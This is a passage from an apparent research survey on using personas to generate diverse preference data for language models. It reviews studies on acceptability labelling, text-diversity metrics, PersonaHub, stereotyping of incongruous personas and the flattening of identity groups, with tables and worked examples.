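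On the advice questions, a simulated judge compared how well the two models' responses suited each persona. For personas from rejected responses, it favoured the new model in 51% of comparisons and the ordinary model in 23%, with the rest tied. For personas from preferred responses, the split was 42% to 28%. On chatbot conversations, the new model did worse than the ordinary one for personas from preferred responses but better for those from rejected responses. Ordinary DPO already favours what most labellers like, so explicit personas help most with less common needs. These results are limited by the judge's reliability, since it agreed with two of the authors only 62% of the time when it could choose a win, a loss or a tie.

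In a small trial, ten computer science students wrote three personas for each of 12 questions and rated both models' answers. They found that the new model's answers suited the personas significantly better and answered the questions about equally well. Because each student wrote three different personas per question, these ratings don't necessarily reflect what the students themselves wanted.

Singh and colleagues also add details to their personas to explain a choice, but they pick many of those choices at random. Inferring the details from human labels ties them to choices people made. But if both replies to the grieving user are secular, a description inferred from the pair is unlikely to mention a wish for prayer.

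### Asking people which responses are acceptable

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians about 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, using topics drawn from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts. Each prompt had three responses from different models, one intended to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position. The models often did not follow these stances, and on sensitive subjects their responses sometimes converged on a safe or hedged answer. The researchers therefore did not treat the three responses as representing fixed positions. Anyone who labels responses by their intended stance should check that each response expresses it, because otherwise the label may be wrong.

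Three participants marked each response to a prompt as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept all, some or none. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses each had majority support. Another 21 prompts had one such response, and one prompt had none. Individual participants accepted more than one response 70% of the time.

Participants accepted 65% of the responses overall. If they had done so at random and independently, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore reflects how readily people accept responses, and does not in itself show that different viewpoints have their own supporters.

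Their written reasons are better evidence of that. For a prompt about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principles against career obligations, and their reasons included its balance and realistic options. Ordinary preference data would record the first response as the winner and omit that the second was also acceptable.

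### What a forced choice loses

Suppose one person finds responses A and B both acceptable, and another accepts only A. If each must choose one, both may choose A, which produces identical labels. DPO then makes B less likely in both cases, even though the first person found it acceptable.

Chua and colleagues show that counting only the top response to each prompt can change the results substantially. The third response won only 14 prompts but had majority support for 73. The first response won 57 prompts and the second won 36, although the second received slightly more acceptances in total. These win counts depend partly on how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had no single top response.

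A simple acceptability rating loses information too. The widow might accept both a religious and a secular reply but much prefer the religious one, and marking both as acceptable would hide that preference. A developer could ask people to mark the acceptable responses first and then choose their favourite. If someone accepts A and B, rejects C and likes A best, the developer can record that A and B both beat C, and that A beats B only as a matter of taste. Asking both questions takes longer, but it distinguishes a bad response from a good one that came second.

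The study is too small to describe Malaysian opinion, as its authors acknowledge. They also assigned prompts at random, so a question about Sabah might have gone to three people with no connection to the region.

### Testing reward models on several preferences

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, built a test of reward models in which the best response changes with the request. Most such tests assume that one response is better for everyone. For each of 1,097 tasks, models wrote four responses that varied in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. Another prompt was then written for each response to make that response the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, a short, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers.

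This check is similar to comparing rewrites for two personas. Each response is the best answer to one request and a wrong answer to the other three. A reward model that ignores the request would therefore rank 50% of pairs correctly and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

The best of 24 reward models and judging methods ranked 70% of pairs correctly, and the highest accuracy at picking the best of four responses was 49%. Both results are well above chance, but the requests stated what the user needed, and a persona often does not. Zhou and Li also reworded each request twice. The reward model with the best pairwise score gave the same full ranking for all three versions 58% of the time. A much larger language model, asked to rank all four responses at once, was about as accurate but gave the same ranking only 16% of the time.

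The test covers only style, but its design would also work for viewpoints, with four opinions in place of the four styles. Models wrote both the requests and the responses. The largest judges were open models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Simulated users without personas

A test can also use simulated users who have no description at all. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected eight good responses to each of 10,402 prompts and scored them with ten existing reward models. They then created each user by giving the reward models different weights:

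$$R_{\text{user}}(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b \, R_b(x, y)$$

Here $R_b$ is the score from reward model $b$ and $w_b$ is that model's weight for the user. Suppose two reward models score response A at 2 and 0, and response B at 1 and 3. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 1.6 and B scores 1.4, so A wins. With weights of 0.5 each, B wins 2 to 1.

The researchers compared 1,000 such users with 1,000 personas from PersonaHub, using a single reward model to score the same responses given each persona's description. Preferences varied far more among the mixtures than among the personas. A majority of users had the same favourite response for only about half the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for the personas. For about 60% of prompts, at least five of the eight responses were some user's favourite, compared with about 30% for the personas.

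This suggests that a thousand personas may not produce a thousand different sets of preferences. But the comparison may understate the differences between personas, because the reward model wasn't specifically trained to use them. Ma and colleagues found that adding a profile generally made such reward models less accurate, and a stronger judge might distinguish the personas better.

Greater disagreement also doesn't make the mixtures realistic. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble people. They compared the users' answers with a US opinion survey, and the match with the whole population scored 0.839 out of 1, higher than any language model in an earlier study. But the same users scored 0.838 against people with incomes below $30,000 and 0.831 against those earning $100,000 or more, so the score barely distinguishes between very different groups. A mixture also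 has no age, beliefs or history, so a developer can't find a matching person and ask whether they would make the same choice.

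## Measuring whether responses differ in substance

Developers can check whether candidate responses differ in substance before paying for labels, but the common automatic measures mostly count repeated words and phrases. They easily detect when a model begins every reply with "Of course!" but are much worse at detecting whether two replies give different advice.

### What the common measures detect

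The compression ratio measures repetition using ordinary file compression. A program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the responses into one file and divide its original size by its compressed size. A file that shrinks from 10,000 bytes to 4,000 has a ratio of 2.5, and a higher ratio means more repetition. They also compute the ratio after replacing each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, to detect repeated sentence patterns even when the words differ.

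Some studies invert this ratio, so it helps to check which version a paper uses. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a higher figure means more variety. Machine-written text, some of it written as personas, scored 0.587 and human text scored 0.541, so machine text can look more varied on this measure.

N-gram diversity counts sequences of words. An n-gram is a run of *n* words, so "how you feel" is a 3-gram. For each length from one to four, the measure divides the number of different n-grams by the total number, then adds the four fractions:

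$$\sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{\text{different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams}}$$

A text that never repeats a word scores 4, the maximum.

Self-repetition measures how often longer phrases recur across responses. For each four-word phrase in a response, it counts the other responses that contain the same phrase. It adds up these counts for each response, takes the logarithm of the total plus one, and averages the results over all responses. If no two responses share a four-word phrase, the score is 0.

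Embeddings are meant to capture meaning. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, treat diversity as a classification problem instead, so a dataset scores higher when its texts are easier to tell apart. BERTScore, an older measure, gives every word its own embedding, matches it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. Any two English texts contain many similar words, so even unrelated texts get a fairly high score. When Shaib and colleagues compared news summaries by six models with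 human-written text, BERTScore barely varied and did not separate the two.

Length affects most of these scores. In the same study, full news articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences averaged 76 words and had a ratio of 2.37. The lower ratio makes the opening sentences look more varied, but when the researchers cut all the texts to equal length, both ratios were 2.27.

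### Three replies to one message

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and a developer has three replies to choose from:

- **A:** Talk to your priest about how you feel.
- **B:** Sharing these emotions with a clergyman might help.
- **C:** Talk to your doctor about how you feel.

A and B give the same advice in different words. C gives different advice from A, but only one word has changed.

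| Pair | Advice | Words in common | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Same | 0 of 8 | 4.00 | 0 |
| A and C | Different | 7 of 8 | 2.86 | 0.69 |

A and C contain 16 words between them, of which 9 are different. Leaving out sequences that run from one reply into the next, they also contain 9 different two-word sequences out of 14, 9 different three-word sequences out of 12, and 9 different four-word sequences out of 10. Their score is therefore 9/16 + 9/14 + 9/12 + 9/10, or about 2.86. A developer who kept the pair with the better scores would keep A and B, but religious and secular readers would have little reason to choose differently between them.

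Embeddings should do better, because "priest" and "clergyman" have similar meanings. But A and C are both short suggestions to talk to someone about one's feelings, so an embedding may put them close together too. The embedding doesn't show that the difference between a priest and a doctor matters more here than a difference in phrasing. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity is meaningful only once someone has stated which differences matter. For preference data, the differences that matter are those that could change a reader's choice.

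### Personas as a source of prompts

The best-known claim that personas produce diversity comes from PersonaHub. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) used web text to generate a billion short descriptions of people, aiming to create varied training data on a huge scale. Adding a different persona to the same instruction changes the result each time, so a request for a mathematics problem might produce one about doses for a nurse and one about timber for a carpenter. Ge and colleagues claimed that the personas could reach almost every perspective contained in a model.

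The first public release, Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), had 200,000 personas and samples of data created with them, including 50,000 mathematics problems, 50,000 logic problems and 50,000 instructions that a user might give a chatbot. The Allen Institute for AI soon adopted the method for its open Tülu 3 models, using about 250,000 Persona Hub personas to write prompts for mathematics, coding and following precise instructions (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024).

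Both projects used personas mainly to supply questions, rather than to write, read or judge responses. A nurse and a carpenter who ask different questions make a dataset more varied, but they don't give a labeller two contrasting answers to the same question.

The method is still in use. *BhashaKritika* (2025) used PersonaHub to generate 164 million personas with an Indian context for training data. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) either sampled a persona's age, region and personality or had a model infer personas from real passages of text.

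In *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared the diversity of persona-derived instruction-following prompts from PersonaHub and Tülu 3 with that of two human-written collections, Dolly and No Robots. The persona-derived prompts were less diverse on all five measures. For example, their compression ratios were higher (2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47) and their n-gram diversity was lower (2.00 and 1.51, against 2.33 and 2.44).

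This is good evidence that using many personas does not guarantee varied prompts, but it does not show that the personas caused the repetition. The comparison includes no model-written prompts made without personas, and those might have been even more repetitive. It also gives no prompt lengths.

### Detailed, brief and no personas

In their main experiment, Kambhatla and colleagues took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly and 100 detailed personas from PersonaHub. They made a brief version of each persona by keeping only its first clause, so "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". Llama-3.3-70B and the larger DeepSeek-V3 answered every prompt as every persona, once with the detailed description and once with the brief one. Both models also answered each prompt once without a persona.

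The researchers repeated all of this with a length limit equal to the length of the human response in Dolly, rounded up to the nearest ten words. In the table, a lower score means more variety on every measure except n-gram diversity, where a higher score means more variety.

| Responses | Compression ratio | Sentence patterns | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
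| Human | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| **Llama, no limit** | | | | | |
| No persona | 2.77 | 5.73 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| Brief | 2.71 | 5.41 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 0.58 |
| Detailed | 2.71 | 5.38 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 0.58 |
| **Llama, length limit** | | | | | |
| No persona | 2.57 | 5.16 | 3.08 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Brief | 2.51 | 5.06 | 3.09 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Detailed | 2.51 | 5.04 | 3.08 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
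| **DeepSeek, no limit** | | | | | |
| No persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Brief | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Detailed | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| **DeepSeek, length limit** | | | | | |
| No persona | 2.29 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Brief | 2.24 | 4.78 | 3.37 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Detailed | 2.20 | 4.71 | 3.38 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Personas lowered the compression ratio a little for both models and made sentence patterns more varied. DeepSeek's n-gram diversity and self-repetition also improved, while Llama's n-gram diversity hardly changed and its self-repetition got worse. The extra detail in the longer persona descriptions made almost no difference, and adding personas never changed BERTScore by more than 0.01.

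For Llama, the length limit lowered the compression ratio by 0.20, while personas lowered it by only 0.06. Some of that improvement probably comes from length itself, since shorter texts tend to score as more diverse. The fairest comparisons are therefore between rows with the same limit, where personas still give a small benefit.

In Kambhatla and colleagues' experiments, detailed personas lowered the compression ratio by 0.12 and 0.14 for two small Llama models, compared with 0.06 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.09 for DeepSeek. These ratios do not support their conclusion that personas help larger models more. The larger DeepSeek model stands out mainly because its responses matched or exceeded human responses in variety on most wording measures.

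The sample responses show what these scores don't measure. When asked how to stay calm in stressful situations, Llama without a persona recommended slow breathing, mindfulness and self-care. As a talent agent, it began "Breathe, darling" and gave mostly the same advice in a very different voice, adding some advice on delegating tasks. When a user asked for day trips near San Francisco, Llama recommended Palm Springs, which is hundreds of miles away, whether it had a detailed persona, a brief one or none.

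In another case, the extra detail did change the substance. The prompt asks what someone would do if aliens gave them the ability to solve any problem on earth. DeepSeek chose climate change, poverty and disease when answering as "an academic", but sustainable textile production when answering as an academic who specialises in historical clothing. We cannot tell from the average scores how often this happens. Detail may also help in other ways. In *DeepPersona* (2025), richer profiles brought simulated citizens' personality scores 17% closer to real data.

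### Why the scores say little about candidate responses

To calculate each score, Kambhatla and colleagues randomly assigned a different persona to each of 100 prompts and measured the 100 responses together. They averaged the scores over 100 such assignments (three for BERTScore, which is slow to calculate). Each set contained only one response per prompt. Replies about day trips and aliens would differ even if the same persona wrote both, so much of the measured variety comes from the prompts.

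Preference data needs variety among responses to the same prompt, but a variety score for the whole dataset can be high even when that variety is missing. Suppose ten prompts each get four responses. All four recommend caution for five of the prompts, and all four recommend taking a risk for the other five. The dataset is evenly split, but no labeller can choose between caution and risk on any prompt.

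The researchers made one comparison within prompts. They embedded DeepSeek's responses to the detailed and brief personas and found an average cosine similarity of 0.79, which suggests that lengthening a description changes the content little. But the two descriptions are of the same person, such as a PR manager, so the responses should be similar. The comparison doesn't show how much responses differ between different kinds of people. Similarity was somewhat higher for longer prompts, perhaps because a detailed request leaves less for the persona to influence.

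So the study does not show whether a nurse and a PR manager give different advice on the same question. In the FSPO study, persona steering made responses to the same question less similar than temperature sampling did, but that study also measured similarity with embeddings, which cannot show which opinions or reasons changed.

Kambhatla and colleagues have published their responses, which include 100 personas' answers to each prompt, so other researchers could measure the variety within prompts without generating those answers again. They would need new responses for the baseline, because each model answered each prompt only once without a persona. Repeated answers from the same persona would also be useful. If the nurse persona recommends a priest in one draw and a doctor in the next, a difference between the nurse and the PR manager may be due to chance.

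### Counting positions

A more direct method is to decide which differences matter for a prompt and then label each response. For the grief prompt, one label might record whether a response recommends comfort from faith, patience, practical help or professional help, and a second would record its reasons. "See your priest, because prayer brings comfort" and "See your priest, because he runs a bereavement group" recommend the same thing but could appeal to different people.

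A language model can do most of the labelling, with some precautions. Its prompt should omit the persona, since the model may otherwise label a reply as religious simply because it is attributed to a devout widow. The categories should include mixed replies and replies that take no position. People should independently label a sample to check the model's accuracy. The number of positions found depends on how fine the categories are, so a comparison between two methods of generating responses must use the same categories for both.

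The developer then counts the distinct positions among the candidates for each prompt and averages over prompts. Measuring the share of pairs that contain two different positions also helps. If one of four candidates recommends faith and three recommend patience, there are two positions, and three of the six possible pairs contain both. If two candidates recommend each, there are still two positions, but four of the six pairs contain both. The value coverage used to evaluate EthosAgents is a related measure, but it counts the values in a single merged answer.

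Another option is QUDSim, which comes with Shaib and colleagues' software and compares texts by the questions they implicitly answer. It should be less sensitive to wording, but it might still rate the priest and doctor replies as similar, since both answer the question of whom to talk to.

A brief literature search found no 2026 study that counts positions per prompt in persona-generated responses and then tests whether real people choose differently between them. Several recent projects do something related:

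- Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write many love stories about a nurse and compared them by the nurse's gender and the type of relationship, instead of by their wording. The usual story had a female nurse in a heterosexual relationship. This is close to the right method, but the stories did not come from personas.
- *Personascope*, a project described on the forum LessWrong, compares different ways of giving a model a persona. Several versions of Lord Voldemort introduced themselves in almost the same way, but their answers to a question involving values ranged from ordinary refusals to advice on finding compromising information about someone. A convincing voice is therefore a poor guide to the values behind it.
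- *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion persona records. In a test of 400 trials, the simulated people showed or correctly withheld an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. This measures whether a model follows its persona, and many personas could pass while giving the same advice.

### Do people choose differently?

The categories may still leave out what readers care about, so the final check has to involve people. The developer asks participants about their views, such as whether they are religious, then shows religious and non-religious participants the same pairs of responses. If the two groups choose in different proportions, the responses differ in a way that matters to them. Asking people to rate how different two texts are is less reliable. Shaib and colleagues cite earlier work in which people tended to confuse a text's diversity with its quality and found it hard to separate content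 from wording.

Comparing groups also helps separate opinion from quality. If two secular replies differ only in how well they are written, both groups favor the better one equally. In the earlier example with one secular and one religious reply, 73% of secular readers and 27% of religious readers chose the secular one. If the secular reply were also better written, raising its reward by 1 for everyone, the figures would rise to 88% and 50%, still a large difference.

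A difference of 73% to 27% would be obvious with 50 people in each group. A study would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller difference, such as 55% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every pair this way would be expensive, but a developer could test a sample and use the results to improve the categories. If religious and secular participants both prefer the doctor's advice to the priest's by the same margin, that pair does not separate the groups, even though the advice is different.

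## Stereotypes and unusual combinations of traits

A persona description leaves out most of a person's opinions, so the model has to fill them in. If the persona is an American liberal and the question is about military spending, the model will probably argue for a smaller budget, because liberals are more likely than conservatives to want one. That is a reasonable guess about one liberal, but it becomes a stereotype when the model gives the same view to every liberal, or to one whose description says they support a larger military.

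Recent models often fill in such gaps. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models on 150 personas and measured how often they made unsupported inferences about a user. The rate was 44.8% for personas that fit common stereotypes and 37.0% for personas that go against them, and all 12 models had a higher rate for the stereotypical personas.

*Persona Perspectives* (2026) suggests how a label can bring other opinions with it. Putting a persona in the system message changes how the model's internal representations of different concepts relate to one another. Steering the model on one concept also shifts others, and the relations measured under a persona help predict these side effects. For a conservative persona, the side effects had a correlation of 0.74 with the relations measured under that persona and 0.57 with those measured under a liberal one.

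### When a stated opinion does not fit the label

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested what happens when a description contains an opinion that is unusual for the person's group. They call this an incongruous persona, meaning one with a trait that makes its other traits less likely. For a group $g$ and an opinion $s$, the condition is roughly

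$$P(s \mid g) < P(s)$$

If 40% of Americans but only 25% of liberals want a larger military, a liberal who wants one is incongruous. If 30% of Americans and 40% of liberals hold another view, a liberal who holds it is congruous, even though most liberals don't.

People who hold some views associated with the other political side are common, though any single combination of views can be rare. In survey data from the Pew Research Center, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

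The researchers built their personas from Pew's data. They took three pairs of groups (liberals and conservatives, Black and white people, men and women) and, for each pair, chose the 20 opinions on which the two groups differed most. They left out opinions held by fewer than 5% of a group so that incongruous personas would not be nearly impossible. Each persona combined one group with one opinion, such as a liberal who believes the military should be much larger.

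Seven models then wrote 50 statements for each persona. Their instructions were to write statements that this person would agree with and others would not. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite. A model's steerability is the share of its statements that supported the assigned opinion. People also labelled 1,200 of the statements, and GPT-4's labels agreed well with theirs (kappa = 0.81). Many of the disagreements concerned mixed statements, such as one that supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants but only after a rigorous background check and a large fine. GPT-4 counted it as support for citizenship, while the human raters thought it more likely to come from someone who wanted stricter enforcement.

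| Subject | Opinion only, no group | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards incongruous personas than congruous ones. The first column shows that adding a group that fits the opinion made almost no difference, while adding one that doesn't fit made the models worse at expressing an opinion they could otherwise express well. The group label therefore seems to interfere with expressing the stated opinion. The models' own views are a less likely cause. When the researchers gave each model the original survey question, its answer matched the side it was easier to steer towards only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

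Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most steerable model tested, fell from 100% to 83.5% in politics, although it followed almost every persona on race and gender. These models date from 2023, and newer ones follow instructions better, so the size of the gap is probably out of date.

A gap like this would matter for preference data. Suppose a developer asks for one response from a liberal who wants a larger military and another from a liberal who wants a smaller one. If errors are independent and occur at the average rates for politics, both responses take their assigned sides in 70% of pairs (0.759 × 0.925). In about 28%, they take the same side, so a labeller can't choose between the two opinions. In the other 2%, they swap sides, so a label by construction would be wrong. Checking the stance of each response would catch both problems.

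### Obedience and variety

Models trained on human preferences followed their personas more often. Among the models built on Llama 2, average steerability was 81.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone, 87.8% with DPO and 90.3% with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF models gained most on opinions associated with liberals and women. They also had different training data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

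These models also expressed a narrower range of views. Liu and colleagues measured this in two ways, using only the statements that supported the assigned opinion. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the statements' embeddings. Entailment diversity uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each pair of statements, it is

$$P(\text{the first contradicts the second}) - P(\text{the first entails the second})$$

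The score runs from −1, when every statement implies the others, to 1, when they all contradict one another. "We need a much bigger army" and "The army should grow a lot" would score close to −1. "A bigger army would deter our enemies" and "A bigger army would create jobs" would score close to 0, because either could be true without the other.

This makes it better suited to preference data than counting shared words. Of the three replies to the grieving user in the previous section, the two that recommend talking to a priest or clergyman should score close to −1 as a pair, and the priest and doctor replies close to 0. But two unrelated statements also score 0, so a high score does not guarantee a useful contrast.

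| Model | Semantic diversity | Entailment diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | −0.45 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, human feedback | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Tulu 2 70B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Tulu 2 70B, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.54 | 0.06 |

GPT-3.5 followed its assigned personas most closely, but its statements largely repeated one another. The researchers report that models trained with human feedback had up to 58.2% less semantic diversity, a figure that probably comes from GPT-3.5. The comparison is fairer among the Llama 2 models, where semantic diversity was lower with human feedback than with supervised fine-tuning, by 22% for the large model and 32% for the small one.

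### Unusual personas and caricature

Models caricatured incongruous personas less than congruous ones, which complicates the case against incongruous personas. A caricature exaggerates the features associated with a group. To measure this, the researchers compared each statement's embedding with typical text about the group and typical text about the opinion. The average score was 0.146 for congruous personas and 0.114 for incongruous ones. Semantic diversity was also slightly lower for incongruous personas, at 0.416 compared with 0.431.

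A model should be less likely to use stock liberal phrases when its persona is a liberal who supports military spending. Consistent with this, models in *The Personalization Mirage* made fewer unsupported inferences about people who defied stereotypes. But the exaggeration score excludes statements that failed to support the assigned opinion. These made up about a quarter of the statements for incongruous political personas, and in them the model followed the stereotype instead. An unusual trait may therefore make successful responses less stereotyped but also less frequent.

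### Learning one person's exceptions

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (November 2026) try to preserve unusual opinions by training on people's actual answers. They give the example of a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the power grid's stability. A model told only that she is an activist would probably predict her opinion incorrectly.

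Their personas are real respondents to Pew surveys, described by details such as political leaning and income. The model receives each persona as ordinary text and as a summary of that text's meaning, which are the two streams of the title. A separate model converts the summary into 384 numbers, and a small network turns those into 32 artificial tokens. The text preserves the details, while the summary is meant to keep the persona stable as a conversation gets longer.

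The researchers then refine the persona with the person's answers to earlier survey questions, alternating between two steps. The first compares the model's internal representation of the persona with each possible answer to a question. If $s(r)$ is its similarity to the person's real answer $r$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(r)/\tau}}{\sum_{r'} e^{s(r')/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers all the options and τ controls how much small differences count. Suppose three options have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and τ is 0.1. The loss is 0.14 if the person chose the first option and 2.14 if they chose the second. Training therefore moves the representation towards the real answer, even if it is unusual for the person's group. The second step adjusts the artificial tokens to make the model more likely to write that answer. Finally, a small set of added weights adapts the model to the task, while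 its original weights stay fixed.

In the main test, the model had to predict a person's answers to survey questions:

| Model | Congruous, before | Congruous, after | Incongruous, before | Incongruous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 35.4% | 28.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.3% | 39.8% | 27.8% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 28.5% | 40.6% | 26.8% | 38.2% |

Accuracy improved for both kinds of persona, but overall accuracy after refinement was still only 38% to 41%. Congruous personas gained slightly more in all three models, so the method did not close the gap between congruous and incongruous personas.

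Chu and colleagues also use "incongruous" more broadly than the earlier study did. They apply it whenever someone's answer differs from the most common one in their group, which happens in 61% of the data. When a question has four options, many such answers are ordinary.

Some of the results for Llama are inconsistent. Its overall accuracy of 40.7% is higher than its accuracy on either kind of persona, which is impossible for an average of the two. For politics, the overall figure is 48.4%, but the separate figures are 17.9% and 12.3%. The experiments that remove one part of the method at a time use Llama and show their largest effect on politics, so they are weak evidence about which part matters. The Qwen and Mistral results don't have this problem.

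The method may not reduce caricature either. On PersonaChat, a dataset of more conventional personas, its responses were more varied than those of three other trained methods, but its exaggeration score was 0.86, compared with 0.73 for ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of added weights.

Chu and colleagues also examined about 400 errors. In 12.5% of them, the model made a person's genuinely contradictory views consistent, for example by portraying a social liberal who supports military spending as liberal on every issue. The researchers suspect that their own consistency training contributes to this. In another 26.5%, the short numerical summary left out less prominent traits, such as a conservative's liberal view on one issue.

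In *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that people's contradictions are often meaningful, and that a simulated person should be able to show the reasons that led them to hold two conflicting views. The activist's concern about the power grid is an example of such a reason. Including the reason in a persona may also help the model keep the opinion, although none of these studies tested that.

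### Models compared with people

A model can follow every stated opinion and still make the members of a group too similar, a problem called flattening. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) measured this by comparing four models with 3,200 people from 16 American demographic groups. Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The questions covered life in the United States, politics, and tasks such as deciding whether a message is offensive.

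The models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 responses to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered about three of five possible positions. When writing as non-binary people, the models often described how difficult it is to have their pronouns ignored. Human participants gave more varied accounts, including one from a transmasculine person who uses both "he" and "they".

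For some groups, the models' answers also sounded more like those of outsiders than those of members. When the topic was life in the United States, this was true of white personas in 23 of 24 combinations of model and measure, and of personas with impaired vision in 18. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border. The researchers think this happens because people rarely state their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often appears in text by someone who isn't blind. On tasks with more constrained answers, personas made little difference and this pattern disappeared.

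Flattening has been attributed to a training loss that rewards likely text. This cannot be the full explanation, because the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as the group does. If 70% of a group would answer yes, a model that answers yes 70% of the time has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.76 for one that answers yes 90% of the time. Later preference training, which reduced variety in Tulu 3, is probably part of the cause.

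The four models date from 2023, but newer ones have similar problems. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the profiles of 2,000 people from the World Values Survey and divided the people into three groups by socioeconomic status. They scored how clearly the groups' answers separated, on a scale where 0 means the groups overlap and 1 means they are completely distinct. The real people scored −0.02 and the simulated ones 0.19. The model made people within a group more alike and the groups more different.

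In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026), four small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, described their emotional reactions to news headlines as different personas. They gave Black personas more negative reactions than white ones in 82 of the 84 comparisons with a statistically significant difference. The pattern also held for headlines that had nothing to do with race, so one word in a persona can change the tone of a response to an unrelated subject. The study did not include real people's reactions, so it cannot show how far the models exaggerate any real difference.

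### Changing how the prompt describes a person

Small changes to a persona prompt can reduce stereotyping. After reviewing 47 earlier papers, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine common formats. These combined three ways of setting the role with three ways of indicating race and gender:

- **Role:** a direct instruction ("You are…"), a description in the third person ("Think of…"), or a short interview in which the persona has already answered questions about themselves.
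- **Identity:** an ordinary phrase ("a Hispanic woman"), labelled categories (race: Hispanic, gender: female), or a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez").

Researchers had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles for personas from 15 groups, then counted the words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas. Portrayals of non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped, with more of these words and less variety. Typical words included "resilience" for Black personas, "heritage" for several non-white groups, and "faith" for Middle Eastern ones. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

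Surnames and the interview format both reduced the number of such words in all five models. They also made descriptions more varied in most models and almost eliminated the switches to other languages. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found similar results with full names, which usually made responses for Black personas more like those of Black participants but helped less for white personas.

Surnames may reduce stereotyping partly because the model doesn't recognize the group. Given "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname associated with Black Americans, one model described a history enthusiast from Paris. This avoids the stereotype but doesn't represent the intended person. Opinion surveys are a better test because the groups' opinions do differ. With the best model, the distance between simulated and real answers was 0.14 for most formats, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format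 lowered it to 0.12 when it stated the person's race and gender, but surnames alone did not reduce the distance. Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers because they put nearly all their probability on one option.

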